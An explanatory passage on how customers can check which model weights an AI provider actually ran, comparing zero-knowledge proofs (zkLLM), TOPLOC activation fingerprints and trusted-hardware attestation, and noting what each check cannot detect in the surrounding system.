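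A commitment does not prove that the provider used those files to write a particular reply. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing anything about the weights. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a system called zkLLM takes several minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Another system, TOPLOC, needs far less computation. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which, unlike SHA-256, gives similar values for similar inputs. The provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's activations to each reply. A verifier runs the same text through the same weights and checks that the fingerprints nearly match, so small rounding differences do not cause a false alarm. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so they would have to rely on a verifier the provider trusts with them.

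Trusted hardware avoids this second run. The processor loads the software and the weights into an isolated area and signs a statement of what it loaded. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. Throughput fell by about 15% with a single request and by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and needs a reliable source for the correct hashes.

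Proving which weights ran does not rule out a change elsewhere in the system. A TOPLOC verifier needs everything the model read, including the system prompt and retrieved documents, but the check would not show why the harness chose those documents. The verifier also recomputes activations for tokens already picked, so it does not test how the provider picked them. Claude's replies during the compiler fault of August 2025 would presumably have passed, and trusted hardware would have run the faulty code and produced a signed attestation for it. In spring 2026, Claude Code was deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and either kind of proof could still have confirmed that the right Claude model was answering.
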